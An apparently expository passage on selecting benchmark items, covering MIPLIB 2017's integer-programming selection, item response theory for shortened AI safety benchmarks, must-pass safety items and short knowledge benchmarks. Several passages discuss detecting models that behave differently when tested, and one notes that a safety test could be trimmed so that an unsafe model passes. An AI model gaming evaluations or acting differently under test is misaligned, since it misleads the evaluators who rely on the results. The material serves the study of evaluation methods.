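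The similarities depend partly on which models are used to compute them. Correlations between the three versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 across benchmarks and were below 0.7 for many of them. Any two versions shared half of their 12 models, so versions computed from entirely separate models would probably agree even less.

The instability affected the selected subsets. Yao and colleagues used a greedy method that tries to give every question in the full collection a similar question in the subset. With 80 questions, the error in a model's predicted overall score was 14.1% of the score when the similarities came from model answers, and 5.0% when they came from the text of the questions, which doesn't depend on any models. With 200 questions, the two kinds of similarity worked about equally well for predicting scores on separate capabilities.

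The 18 models also came from only seven families or providers, and related models tend to share training data and methods. If the peculiarities of models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5 on a given question, 18 models in seven equal families provide about as much information on its difficulty as ten unrelated models. A bootstrap should resample whole families, because resampling single models treats related models as independent evidence and makes the estimates look too precise.

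An evaluator with so few models can also use the Rasch model instead of estimating discriminations. The optimiser then can't favour items whose discriminations were overestimated, and no item's estimated information can exceed 0.25. Errors in difficulty remain, but they reduce information only slightly. With 12 unrelated models, the best-case standard error of a difficulty is 0.58, and an item whose difficulty differs from a model's ability by that much still has information of 0.23. The drawback is that the evaluator can no longer prefer items that really do discriminate better.

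## MIPLIB 2017: a solver benchmark chosen by integer programming

A committee can also choose a test without a response model, and then it has no item parameters to overestimate. The optimisation community did this when it renewed MIPLIB, the library of problems it has used to compare solvers since 1992. Solvers like those that assemble educational tests took the place of test takers, and instances took the place of items. An instance is a mixed-integer programme with all its data filled in, such as the problem of planning production for one set of orders.

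The previous benchmark set, 87 instances from 2010, had become too easy. In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2020) took the fastest of three commercial solvers on each instance and found that the average running time had fallen from 36.3 to 13.5 seconds by the end of 2018. Earlier committees had picked the instances by hand, relying on experience to avoid too many similar ones. The new committee, whose 21 members included developers of nine solvers, wrote its requirements as mixed-integer programmes.

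| Stage | Instances left |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 5,721 |
| After removing trivial cases and duplicates | 5,666 |
| After thinning out large groups | 2,182 |
| Collection | 1,065 |
| Part of the collection suitable for benchmarking | 499 |
| Benchmark set | 240 |

### Filters, features and running times

The submissions were very uneven. One production-planning model accounted for 360 instances, and the MiniZinc Challenge, a programming competition, accounted for 988. A random sample would have reproduced this imbalance, so the committee aimed to cover the different kinds of instance.

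MIPLIB 2017 first put instances built from the same model with different data into one model group. Anonymous instances from NEOS, a free online server that solves users' problems, couldn't be grouped this way, so a clustering algorithm sorted them into 110 groups of similar instances.

Similarity depended on 105 features computed from the instance itself, such as its size, the share of 0-1 unknowns, the spread of its coefficients and the types of constraint. These features are available even for an instance that no solver can solve. Like the text-based similarities of Yao and colleagues, they do not depend on which test takers are in the sample.

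The committee also ran eight solvers on every submission for up to four hours each, which took almost 40 years of processor time. All eight solved 1,155 instances, while 1,969 were not solved by any. An instance was suitable for the benchmark set only if at least one solver had solved it and the median time was above ten seconds. Other rules excluded numerically delicate instances, very large ones and those with features that some solvers do not support. Of the 5,666 instances, 3,407 failed at least one rule.

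### Thinning out large groups

For each model group with more than five instances, a small programme chose the κ instances that differed most from one another. Here κ was 5 for groups of up to ten and 10 for larger groups. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the features of instances i and j, and D is the largest distance in the group, the model is

maximise z

subject to z ≤ D − (D − dᵢⱼ)xᵢxⱼ for every pair

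and Σ xᵢ = κ

If the selection includes both i and j, the constraint becomes z ≤ dᵢⱼ. Otherwise it becomes z ≤ D, which has no effect. The programme therefore maximises the smallest distance between any two selected instances. This is a maximin model like the one for the 40-question language test, with distances in place of information. The selection also had to include at least one suitable instance from the group, if there were any.

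The product xᵢxⱼ needs an extra variable for each pair, so the group of 360 has 64,620 extra variables. Gurobi took about 800 seconds on that group and less than 500 on each of the others.

A greedy rule that repeatedly adds the instance farthest from its nearest selected neighbour would have been much faster. The smallest distance between the instances it selects is always at least half the best possible. To see why, suppose the best κ instances are all at least 10 apart. No selected instance can be closer than 5 to two of them, so while fewer than κ have been selected, at least one of the best instances is 5 or more away from every selected instance. The rule therefore always adds an instance at least 5 away from those already selected. Greedy selection has no such guarantee for maximin information.

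### Balance without an ability scale

Gleixner and colleagues clustered the remaining 2,182 instances 11 times, each time using one group of related features. Each run gave between 7 and 43 clusters, for a total of 261. They did not cluster the instances once using all 105 features and take the same number from each cluster, because with that many features, the nearest and farthest neighbours of an instance are almost equally far away, and the result depends heavily on how each feature is scaled.

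Every instance belongs to 11 clusters at once, so equal numbers from all of them are out of reach. The programme instead requires, for each cluster c,

0.5 δ_c y ≤ sum of x over the cluster's instances ≤ 1.5 δ_c y

The number δ_c measures how much the instances in the cluster differ from one another, so a more varied cluster contributes more. The solver chooses the continuous variable y together with the x's, with one value of y per clustering. If y is 2, a cluster with δ = 8 must supply between 8 and 24 instances, and one with δ = 12 between 12 and 36. Topic quotas in an educational test are fixed in advance, but here the solver can raise y and enlarge the collection, as long as the number of instances from each cluster stays within its new range.

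Two exceptions kept the collection from becoming too small. The 36 smallest clusters had no lower limit, because a cluster with few instances would have held down y for its whole clustering. The 12 unusually large clusters had no upper limit, which weakens the protection against choosing too many similar instances where that is most likely to happen. The limits on model groups and sources therefore matter most in those large clusters.

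| Requirement | Collection | Benchmark set |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced clusterings | 11 by features | 11 by features and 24 by solver performance |
| Instances per model group | at most 5 | at most 2, or 1 if from NEOS |
| Instances per submitter | at least 1 | no rule |
| Share from MiniZinc | at most 5% | at most 5% |
| Share from NEOS | at most 33% | no limit |
| Share with only 0-1 unknowns | at most 20% | at most 20% |
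| Share with up to 2,000 unknowns | at most 20% | at most 20% |
| Share with up to 10,000 unknowns | at most 50% | at most 50% |
| Total running time | no rule | at most 32 days |
| Objective | most instances, suitable ones counted twice | most instances, with extra weight for hard ones |

The committee limited purely 0-1 instances because many of them are academic puzzles. It limited NEOS instances because little is known about where they come from.

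The choice of tolerance in the balance constraint, which was set at 50%, had a large effect. At 10% the programme had no solution, and at 20% the solver found none in 15 minutes. A tolerance of 30% gave a collection of 740 instances, 50% gave 1,065, and 90% gave only 1,140. The programme was reasonably quick to solve at tolerances of 30% or more. Collecting the running times took far more computing than choosing the instances.

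### Keeping the set fair to every solver

Each solver is fast on different instances, and each of the eight was the fastest on at least one. A careless selection could therefore change the ranking. To prevent this, Gleixner and colleagues grouped the 499 suitable instances in three ways for each solver:

1. By rank of the solver's own running time, in 11 clusters of equal size.
2. By rank of its running time relative to its fastest rival, again in 11 equal clusters.
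3. By running time in seven fixed intervals, the last of which ends at four hours.

Instances that the solver had failed to solve formed two more clusters in each grouping, depending on whether one rival or several had solved them. The balance constraint applied to all these clusters, with δ_c equal to the cluster's size. Each solver's easy, hard and relatively favourable instances therefore had to appear in roughly the same proportions as among the 499.

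The second grouping guards most directly against a choice of instances that skews the solver ranking. The academic solver SCIP did best against its rivals on a cluster of 21 instances, only eight of which were also among those it solved fastest. Balancing absolute times alone would have left the selection of most of the other 13 uncontrolled.

The tolerance is still wide. The benchmark set takes 48% of the suitable instances, so a proportional share of SCIP's 21 best instances would be about ten. With y at 0.48, the constraint allows any number from 6 to 15. This prevents gross favouritism but could allow a smaller bias towards one solver.

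The objective gave more weight to harder instances. Each instance counted as 1 + √t/20, where t is the fastest solver's time in seconds, so an instance with a fastest time of 100 seconds counted 1.5, and one with a fastest time of an hour counted 4. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it puts solvers with unusual strengths at a disadvantage. If one solver finishes an instance in a second and all the others fail, the instance counts only 1.05. The balance constraints limit this effect but do not remove it.

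With a limit of two hours per instance, a solver with median running times would take about 14 days to run the 240 selected instances, so the 32-day limit did not affect the selection.

### Decisions by hand and checks on the result

People still made many of the important decisions by choosing the features, the number of clusters, the percentage limits, the tolerance and the square root in the objective. MIPLIB offers the two main selection programmes and the feature data for download, so anyone can change these settings and see which instances would have been selected.

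Gleixner and colleagues checked whether related instances had similar features. They linked each instance to the five most similar ones, which connected 0.7% of all pairs but 73% of pairs from the same model group. Part of this agreement is circular, because the NEOS groups were based on the same features, but without the NEOS instances the share rose to 82%.

The new set was also much harder. A solver with median running times needed more than an hour for 67% of the instances, compared with 17% in the 2010 set. The 240 instances were significantly harder than the 499 from which they came for four of the eight solvers, while the difference was not significant for the other four. Gleixner and colleagues regard this as a good compromise between a hard set and a representative one. But the extra difficulty may have affected some solvers more than others, which the performance clusters were meant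 to prevent. Comparing the solvers' ranking and the ratios of their running times on the 240 instances and on the 499 would test this directly.

Two of the 240 instances later turned out to be on the border between having a solution and having none, so whether a solver reported a solution depended on how much rounding error it tolerated. Solving a variant of the selection programme gave the smallest change that replaced them and kept the set balanced, and the maintainers published the new version in June 2019.

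### A competitor's own selection

Five of the paper's 16 authors worked for companies that sell solvers, so vendors helped choose the problems used to test their own products. In education, it would be strange for the people who prepare candidates to help choose the questions. The vendors' knowledge was useful, and rivals could watch each other during the selection, but they had less control over how a company reported its results.

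*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) reports that Gurobi, which had been represented on the committee, chose 99 of the 240 instances itself and advertised results on them at the 2018 conference where the set was released.

| Speed advantage claimed or measured for Gurobi | Over CPLEX | Over Xpress |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised, 99 instances | 2.69 times | 5.51 times |
| Mittelmann's benchmark, all 240 instances | 1.48 times | 2.01 times |

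The gap came from the scoring method as well as the choice of instances. According to *MIP Benchmarking*, a post by FICO, which makes Xpress, the advertised figures used a score that adds penalties to some running times, so they were not speed ratios. Gurobi retracted the claim and apologised. IBM, which owns CPLEX, and FICO then had their results removed from Mittelmann's benchmarks, and he removed Gurobi's as well.

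A balanced test set doesn't prevent biased comparisons if a competitor reports results on only part of it or tunes a solver to the published instances. In a later statement about leaving Mittelmann's benchmarks, Gurobi cited the small size of many test sets and the effort needed to detect such tuning.

### What an AI benchmark committee could copy

MIPLIB's limits on model groups could apply to AI evaluation suites almost unchanged. Questions written from one template, or tasks from one software project, could form a group, with at most two or five items selected from it. The committee could also compute features such as prompt length, answer format and required tools, cluster the items separately by each kind of feature, and use the same balance constraint. These steps don't require an ability scale or hundreds of calibrated models.

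Protecting competitors could be simpler for an AI suite than for MIPLIB, because most AI items are scored right or wrong. For each developer's model, the items it answered correctly would form one cluster and the rest another. The tolerance would have to be much narrower than MIPLIB's. If a model answers half the pool correctly, a tolerance of 50% would let its accuracy on the selected items range from 25% to 75%, while a tolerance of 5% would keep it between 47.5% and 52.5%. This method would protect only developers whose models are in the data, so a newcomer with different strengths could still be at a disadvantage.

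But developers should not see the items, because they could train their models on them. Developers could agree on the features, limits and objective, and an independent body could then run the programme on a private pool. That body could publish the features and scores under anonymous item numbers, so that every developer could verify the selection without reading the items.

MIPLIB's rule against unsolved instances also needs changing for AI suites. It makes sense for solvers, since four instances in the 2003 edition were still unsolved 15 years later. AI models improve faster, and a benchmark without unsolved tasks may soon be too easy. The committee could include tasks that no model has solved if a person has shown they can be done.

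Two equally balanced benchmarks can differ in how precisely they separate two competitors. MIPLIB's integer programmes set no target for this precision, whereas educational test assembly starts from one. If a committee choosing an AI evaluation suite needs a certain precision, it has to add a constraint based on item information or on the variation in score differences between models.

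## Safety benchmarks shortened by item information

Researchers have used item information to choose short versions of AI safety benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, for instance by refusing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. They treated a safe answer as a correct one, so a model's ability θ is its tendency to answer safely.

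For each benchmark, they held out ten models at random, calibrated the items on the other models and chose a subset of items. They then compared the ranking of the ten held-out models on the subset with their ranking by safety score on the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits and measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings. With ten models, a ρ of 0.90 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by 1.3 places, and a ρ of 0.73 means that they typically differ by 2.1 places.

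### Total information and summed standard errors

One of their rules sums each item's information over all the training models and selects the items with the highest totals. An item's total does not depend on which items are already in the subset, so the rule can select many items that measure the same models well.

Another rule is greedy. At each step it adds the item that most reduces the sum of the training models' standard errors,

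Σₘ 1/√I(θₘ)

where I(θₘ) is the subset's information at the ability of model m. A standard error falls fastest where information is low, so the rule favours items that suit poorly measured models. In this it resembles the maximin objective, but it weighs all the models instead of only the worst-measured one.

Suppose nine training models have an ability of 2 and one has an ability of −2, and the pool contains many Rasch items with difficulties of 2 and −2. A hard item has a total information of 2.27 across the ten models and an easy one 0.41, so the first rule takes only hard items until they run out. The greedy rule takes two hard items and then an easy one, because by then the tenth model's standard error is more than three times the others'.

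Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a version of the greedy rule that picks items in turn from four difficulty bands. None of their rules has a content quota. AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark they shortened most, divides harmful requests into 314 risk categories, and a subset of 38 items can cover at most 38 of them.

### Fixed subsets against random ones

The table compares the fixed subsets with random items and with adaptive selection, which Spagliardi and colleagues did using Fluid Benchmarking. The subset length is the shortest they tried at which adaptive selection reached a ρ of 0.90. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection was still below 0.90 at 3,000 items, the largest subset they tried.

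| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items in subset | Adaptive | Greedy, standard errors | Total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
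| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The greedy subset was never more than 0.05 behind adaptive selection, even though it gave every model the same items. Ranking items by total information did worse, especially on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. But the greedy subset clearly beat random items on only three of the six benchmarks, and on AIR-Bench random subsets matched it at about 50 items.

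On SafetyBench, random items scored with the same response model also reached 0.97, so the problem was the selection rather than the scoring. Calibration error is a likely cause. Ten of the 29 models were held out, leaving only 19 to estimate the discriminations. With 19 models, the standard error for an item with a discrimination of 1 is at least about 0.6. WMDP also had 19 training models, and the greedy subset did no better than random there either. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when discriminations vary widely. These two benchmarks had the widest variation, but estimation error may have produced part of that variation.

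Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, split the models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discriminations in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Pulling the estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so items that keep 68% of their estimated discrimination have only about 46% of their estimated peak information.

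With these corrected estimates, they built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each ability they had identified. The fixed tests predicted held-out models' full scores with less error than random items did: 0.047 against 0.062 for refusal of harmful requests, 0.041 against 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 against 0.067 for harm that depends on context. When they combined all eight benchmarks into one score, random items became more accurate than the fixed test beyond 50 items. A random sample estimates the full average without bias, while the most informative items may not be typical of the rest.

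### SSP-Bench and CalibratedRubric

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, cite test assembly as the model for their selection step. Their system has a language model write new test prompts on safety, hallucination and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests). For privacy, it fills made-up personal details into legal and medical documents and combines them with fixed tasks, such as paraphrasing the text. It then tries the prompts on a panel of models and selects the final items by a weighted sum of four properties:

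- difficulty, the share of models that fail the item
- separability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass it
- diversity, the smallest distance between the texts of any two selected items
- novelty, the average distance to the nearest items of an existing benchmark

Separability has a weight of 5. The selection is greedy and skips any item whose text is too close to one already chosen.

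SSP-Bench borrows an idea from psychometrics, which is to start with a pre-tested pool and choose the items that best distinguish test takers. It does not fit a response model, so it has no estimates of ability or discrimination and no target for precision. Separability looks like the Rasch information formula, p(1 − p), but p is an average over models of different abilities. An item that only the safer half of the panel passes and an item that only the less safe half passes both score 0.25, the maximum. A fitted two-parameter model could give the second item a negative discrimination, a sign that something is wrong with it.

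The emphasis on separability also added little. Deniz and colleagues scored each selection from 0 to 1 by combining the stability of its rankings with the share of model pairs it separated by more than one percentage point. On safety, random selection scored 0.896, selection by difficulty alone 0.947 and the full objective 0.954. On hallucination, selection by difficulty alone scored 0.861 and the full objective 0.863. The selected items are harder than the pool they come from, so although Llama 3.3 70B answered 51.7% of the final safety prompts safely, this figure does not estimate how it would do on harmful requests in general.

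Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, took over more of the theory. Their items are yes-or-no criteria that language models use to grade long answers, such as financial research reports. They discard criteria on which the graders often disagree, fit a two-parameter model to the rest, and greedily choose a set that maximises

Σ πₖ log(1 + I(θₖ))

over 41 ability levels θₖ from −4 to 4, where the weights πₖ follow a normal distribution. The logarithm gives the objective diminishing returns. A criterion with information of 0.25 adds 0.22 to the logarithm at a level where the set has no information yet, but only 0.05 where it already has 4. The objective is submodular, so the greedy set reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

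On financial decision-support tasks, greedy selection needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full set, while random selection needed 131. On tasks that required reasoning from evidence, greedy selection needed 28 and random selection needed 51. Most of this gain came from using the criteria's information in any way, rather than from the greedy rule itself. The greedy rule raised the average rank correlation by 0.008 and 0.006 on these two sets compared with ranking the criteria by average information, and the differences on the other four sets were not significant.

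CalibratedRubric has no content constraints, so a question could lose all its criteria. Several criteria also grade the same answer, which makes them dependent, like exam questions on a shared passage. Chen and colleagues left checking for this dependence to future work. They also did not compare the greedy sets with exact solutions, which a solver could provide by approximating the logarithm with a series of straight lines in a mixed-integer programme.

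### Safety items that measure reasoning

An item can be highly informative about something other than safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, fits a response model with several abilities to 100 AI models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis found two main abilities without using the benchmarks' labels, and Ai2 interprets them as general reasoning and safety. Lower values on the safety scale go with safer answers, so the table gives correlations with that scale without their signs.

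| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | refusal of harmful but not of harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | absence of social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
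| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ describes situations in which a model might rely on a stereotype, but answering its questions also requires keeping track of who did what. Its scores share 72% of their variance with general reasoning and almost none with safety. WMDP counts a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity as safe, so weaker models look safer. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose the most informative items from WMDP's biology section, they were therefore probably choosing the items that best measure knowledge, with the scores reversed.

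Scores on different items can also be negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Deniz and colleagues compared SSP-Bench's safety ranking with an existing leaderboard that averages nine tests. The correlation was practically zero for the average of all nine, but 0.67 for the seven refusal tests. The other two tests check a model's output for harmful language, and models that refuse did poorly on them.

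A test maker can set a separate information target for each ability, or quotas for the different kinds of item. Ai2 found that 10% of the questions, chosen for information while keeping a mix of difficulties, gave nearly the same picture of the AI models' abilities. Ai2 tested this only on the benchmarks used to fit its statistical model, and all the AI models dated from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 also warns that somebody could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

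### Items that every model passes

A more basic problem with selecting safety test items by information is that the short test drops items nearly every model passes, because they carry almost no information. But a failure like giving working instructions for a nerve agent, even if very few models make it, may be what the safety test is meant to find.

Items that every model passes usually drop out even earlier. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose scores have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With 77 models, an item that only one model fails has a variance of 0.013, so this filter removes only unanimous items. Chen and colleagues assign such items zero information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove them too, and they call an item that every model passes "useless" in a plain-language post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

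Dropping items that every model passes is correct if the purpose is to rank the models, because those items cannot change the ranking. But certification compares each model with a fixed standard, so passing those items is still evidence that a model meets it. Driving tests, for example, check whether candidates stop at red lights, even though nearly all of them do.

A unanimous result may also be luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per model and item. If each of 192 models fails an item 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance that none of them fails it if each is tested once. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 83%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly on one model, which failed about 5.5% of the time even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the answers.

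### A target at the pass mark

If the standard for certification is a point on the ability scale, ordinary test assembly can be used by setting the information target at that point. *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation* proposed this for tests of whether students have mastered a subject, judging each item by its information at the mastery score. Adaptive tests that only sort people into categories can also choose items by their information at the nearest cutoff, a rule that Suen (2022) compared with others in simulations.

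Suppose a typical model has an ability of 0 and the pass mark is −3. For Rasch items, changing the target ability from 0 to −3 reverses the order of the first and third items in the table.

| Difficulty | Typical model passes | Model at the pass mark passes | Information at 0 | Information at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| −1.5 | 82% | 18% | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| −3 | 95% | 50% | 0.045 | 0.250 |
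| −7.6 | 99.95% | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

A form needs 40 items with a difficulty of −3, or about 220 with a difficulty of 0, to reach a standard error of 0.32 at the pass mark. But the test maker has to estimate these low difficulties, and can't do so for an item that no model in the calibration data fails. Adding models without safety training to the calibration sample would help.

Even a barely acceptable model must pass the last item in the table 99% of the time. The item has little information at either level, so it is still left out of the form when the target moves to the pass mark. The same is true of any item with a standard close to "never fail". A single ability is also a poor guide to a failure peculiar to one model and one kind of request, because under the response model, an AI model that handles harder items safely will almost certainly handle the easier ones too.

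### A quota of must-pass items

Such items need a constraint of their own. If M is the set of items that every acceptable model must pass, the rule

sum of x over the items in M ≥ m

forces at least m of them into the form, and similar rules can require some from each category of harm. A greedy method can fill these places first and choose the rest by information.

The quota makes the ranking less precise. A form of 50 items with information of 0.25 each has total information of 12.5 and a standard error of 0.28. If the quota gives 20 of those places to items that a model passes 99% of the time, the total falls to 7.7 and the standard error rises to 0.36.

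Easy items also help reveal a model that behaves differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious on some HarmBench items and looked for patterns of answers that were improbable given the model's estimated ability. They detected at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. The method depends on items that differ in their chance of a safe answer. If that chance were 50% for every item, all patterns would be equally probable, so none could look suspicious.

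Running twenty must-pass items once each is not enough to certify a low failure rate. If a model fails each item 1% of the time, the test has only an 18% chance of catching a failure. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator needs about 300 runs. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so the evaluator should set it according to the failure rate they want to rule out.

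A shorter ranking test leaves room for some of these runs. Cutting AIR-Bench from 5,694 items to 38 frees enough runs to try 18 must-pass prompts 300 times each. If a model never fails a prompt in 300 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that prompt is below about 1%. Running the full benchmark once would not show this for any single prompt.

The evaluator still has to choose the prompts. For safety-critical questions, *CalibratedRubric* suggests minimising the expected cost of violations the test would miss, but Chen and colleagues had no data on these costs and did not test the idea. Prompts with no failures in a few runs can still have different failure rates, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes learning from those first runs which kinds of prompt are risky, and running those more often.

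For very rare failures, even this takes too many runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. It uses the changes safety training made to a model's word probabilities to make failures more frequent, measures the higher rates and extrapolates back to the original model. For versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with up to roughly 1,000 graded answers and a scan of ungraded ones that takes little compute. It needs the word probabilities from before and after safety training, which outside evaluators usually cannot get for commercial models.

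## Short question benchmarks compared with random samples

On several safety benchmarks, random questions ranked the models about as well as questions chosen to be informative. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning allow a closer test of whether selection helps, because hundreds of models' answers to them are public. The comparison is fair only if both sets of questions are scored by equally good methods. Otherwise, a carefully chosen set scored with a fitted statistical model may outperform a random set scored by a plain average because of the scoring alone.

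### Three short benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. It reports that estimates of accuracy on the full set were off by an average of under two percentage points for the language models of that time. If a model answers 60% of all the questions correctly, its plain average over 100 random questions would be off by about four points on average.

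Their best-known method fits a response model to the answers of models already tested, the reference models. It then clusters questions with similar item parameters and selects the most central question from each cluster. It estimates a new model's score by combining the average on the selected questions, weighted by cluster size, with the response model's predictions for the remaining questions.

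Later in 2024, metabench reduced six benchmarks to 858 questions in total. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), metabench's main selection step divides the range of the reference models' abilities into bins that hold equal numbers of models, and takes the most informative question for each bin. This concentrates the test's information at the ability levels where most of the models are.

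*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), by Gignac and Ilić, describes short forms of HellaSwag, Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each form has about 60 questions, a length based on human intelligence tests, which typically have 15 to 60 items. Gignac and Ilić selected the questions using psychometric principles and the answers of 591 models. The forms were very reliable, with a coefficient omega (the share of the variance in total scores that comes from what the items have in common) between 0.96 and 0.99.

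Yet scores on the short and full versions correlated at only about 0.90. Predicting the full score from the short one therefore gives a typical error of 44% of the standard deviation between models. Random error in such reliable forms is too small to explain this. The relation between the two scores may be curved, or the selected questions may measure something slightly different from the full benchmark.

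### Measuring ability and predicting a score

A set of questions can measure an ability precisely and still predict the full score badly. Suppose a benchmark has 50 reasoning questions and 50 trivia questions, and only the reasoning questions discriminate well under a response model with a single ability. A subset selected by information will then contain only reasoning questions.

| | Reasoning questions correct | Trivia questions correct | Full score |
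|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% | 55% |

A form of 20 reasoning questions estimates reasoning accuracy with a standard error of 10 points, compared with 14 points for a mixed form with ten questions of each kind. But no formula can recover Model A's 20-point lead in full score from the reasoning answers alone, even if the form includes all 50 reasoning questions.

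A sample can also predict the full score well but measure ability poorly. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 questions from a large benchmark of equally difficult Rasch items. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is 5 points for the full score and 0.20 for ability. For a model that answers 98% correctly, it is 1.4 points for the score but 0.71 for ability. Nearly all strong models get about the same score on such easy questions, which makes the score easy to predict but ability hard to estimate.

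Most comparisons with random samples measure how well a subset predicts the full score. This favours random samples, because their average is an unbiased estimate of that score. A subset that predicts the full score less accurately than a random sample may still measure ability better.

### Selection as regression

Bowyer and colleagues split the task into choosing the questions (feature selection) and learning from the reference models how to estimate the full score from the answers (regression).

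For the selection they used a greedy method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It starts with the question whose answers are most closely related to the full score, and then repeatedly adds the question with the highest value of

I(question, full score) / average I(question, each question already chosen)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose one question has a mutual information of 0.30 with the full score and an average of 0.20 with the questions already chosen, while a second has 0.20 and 0.08. The ratios are 1.5 and 2.5, so the method picks the second question, which is less relevant but overlaps less with those already chosen. Selecting by relevance alone gave worse results.

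The scoring uses ridge regression, which gives each question a weight and penalises large weights. A tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 questions, so without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce the scores of 30 reference models exactly. A second version also uses pairs of questions, so that answering both correctly can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

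Bowyer and colleagues used right-or-wrong answers from 448 models on seven benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and from about 80 models on six benchmarks of HELM Lite. They took 15, 30 or 50 reference models, spread over the range of scores, and tested the methods on the rest. Each subset contained 5, 10 or 15% of a benchmark's questions. They compared the methods with plain random samples and with a much stronger baseline, which draws 10,000 random subsets, fits a regression for each on three quarters of the reference models, and keeps the subset whose regression best predicts the scores of the remaining quarter.

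The table gives results for 10% subsets and 30 reference models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Questions | Scoring | Error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | regression with pairs | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| mRMR | regression | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | regression with pairs | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| Clusters by item parameters | method of Maia Polo and colleagues | 2.35 | 0.80 |
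| Best of 10,000 random subsets | regression | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| Random | plain average | 3.54 | 0.77 |
| Clusters by models' answers | weighted average | 4.88 | 0.74 |

When both were scored the same way, mRMR's error was 10 to 16% lower than that of the best random subset. The gap between 1.93 and 3.54 is much wider, but it combines the effects of selection and scoring. Selection improved ranking even without regression. In a separate comparison that scored both subsets by a plain average, τ was 0.82 for the mRMR questions and 0.76 for the searched ones, so 9% and 12% of model pairs, respectively, were in the wrong order.

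mRMR with pairs also did best at 5% and 15%, again with 30 reference models. By the usual formula for sampling error, the plain random average would be off by about 5.1 points at 5% and 2.8 points at 15%. A random sample would need about 27% of the questions to match the 1.93 that mRMR reached with 10%. With only 15 reference models, however, mRMR could not identify the useful questions reliably, and the method of Maia Polo and colleagues had lower errors.

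### Models stronger than the reference models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had already questioned the need for careful selection. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that a random sample combined with regression beat most of them. They also introduced a method inspired by augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which uses the reference models only to correct for a sample that happens to be too easy or too hard.

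AIPW's regression learns from the new model's own answers. It predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly from how the reference models did on that question. If the sample contains n of the benchmark's N questions, the estimate is

sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

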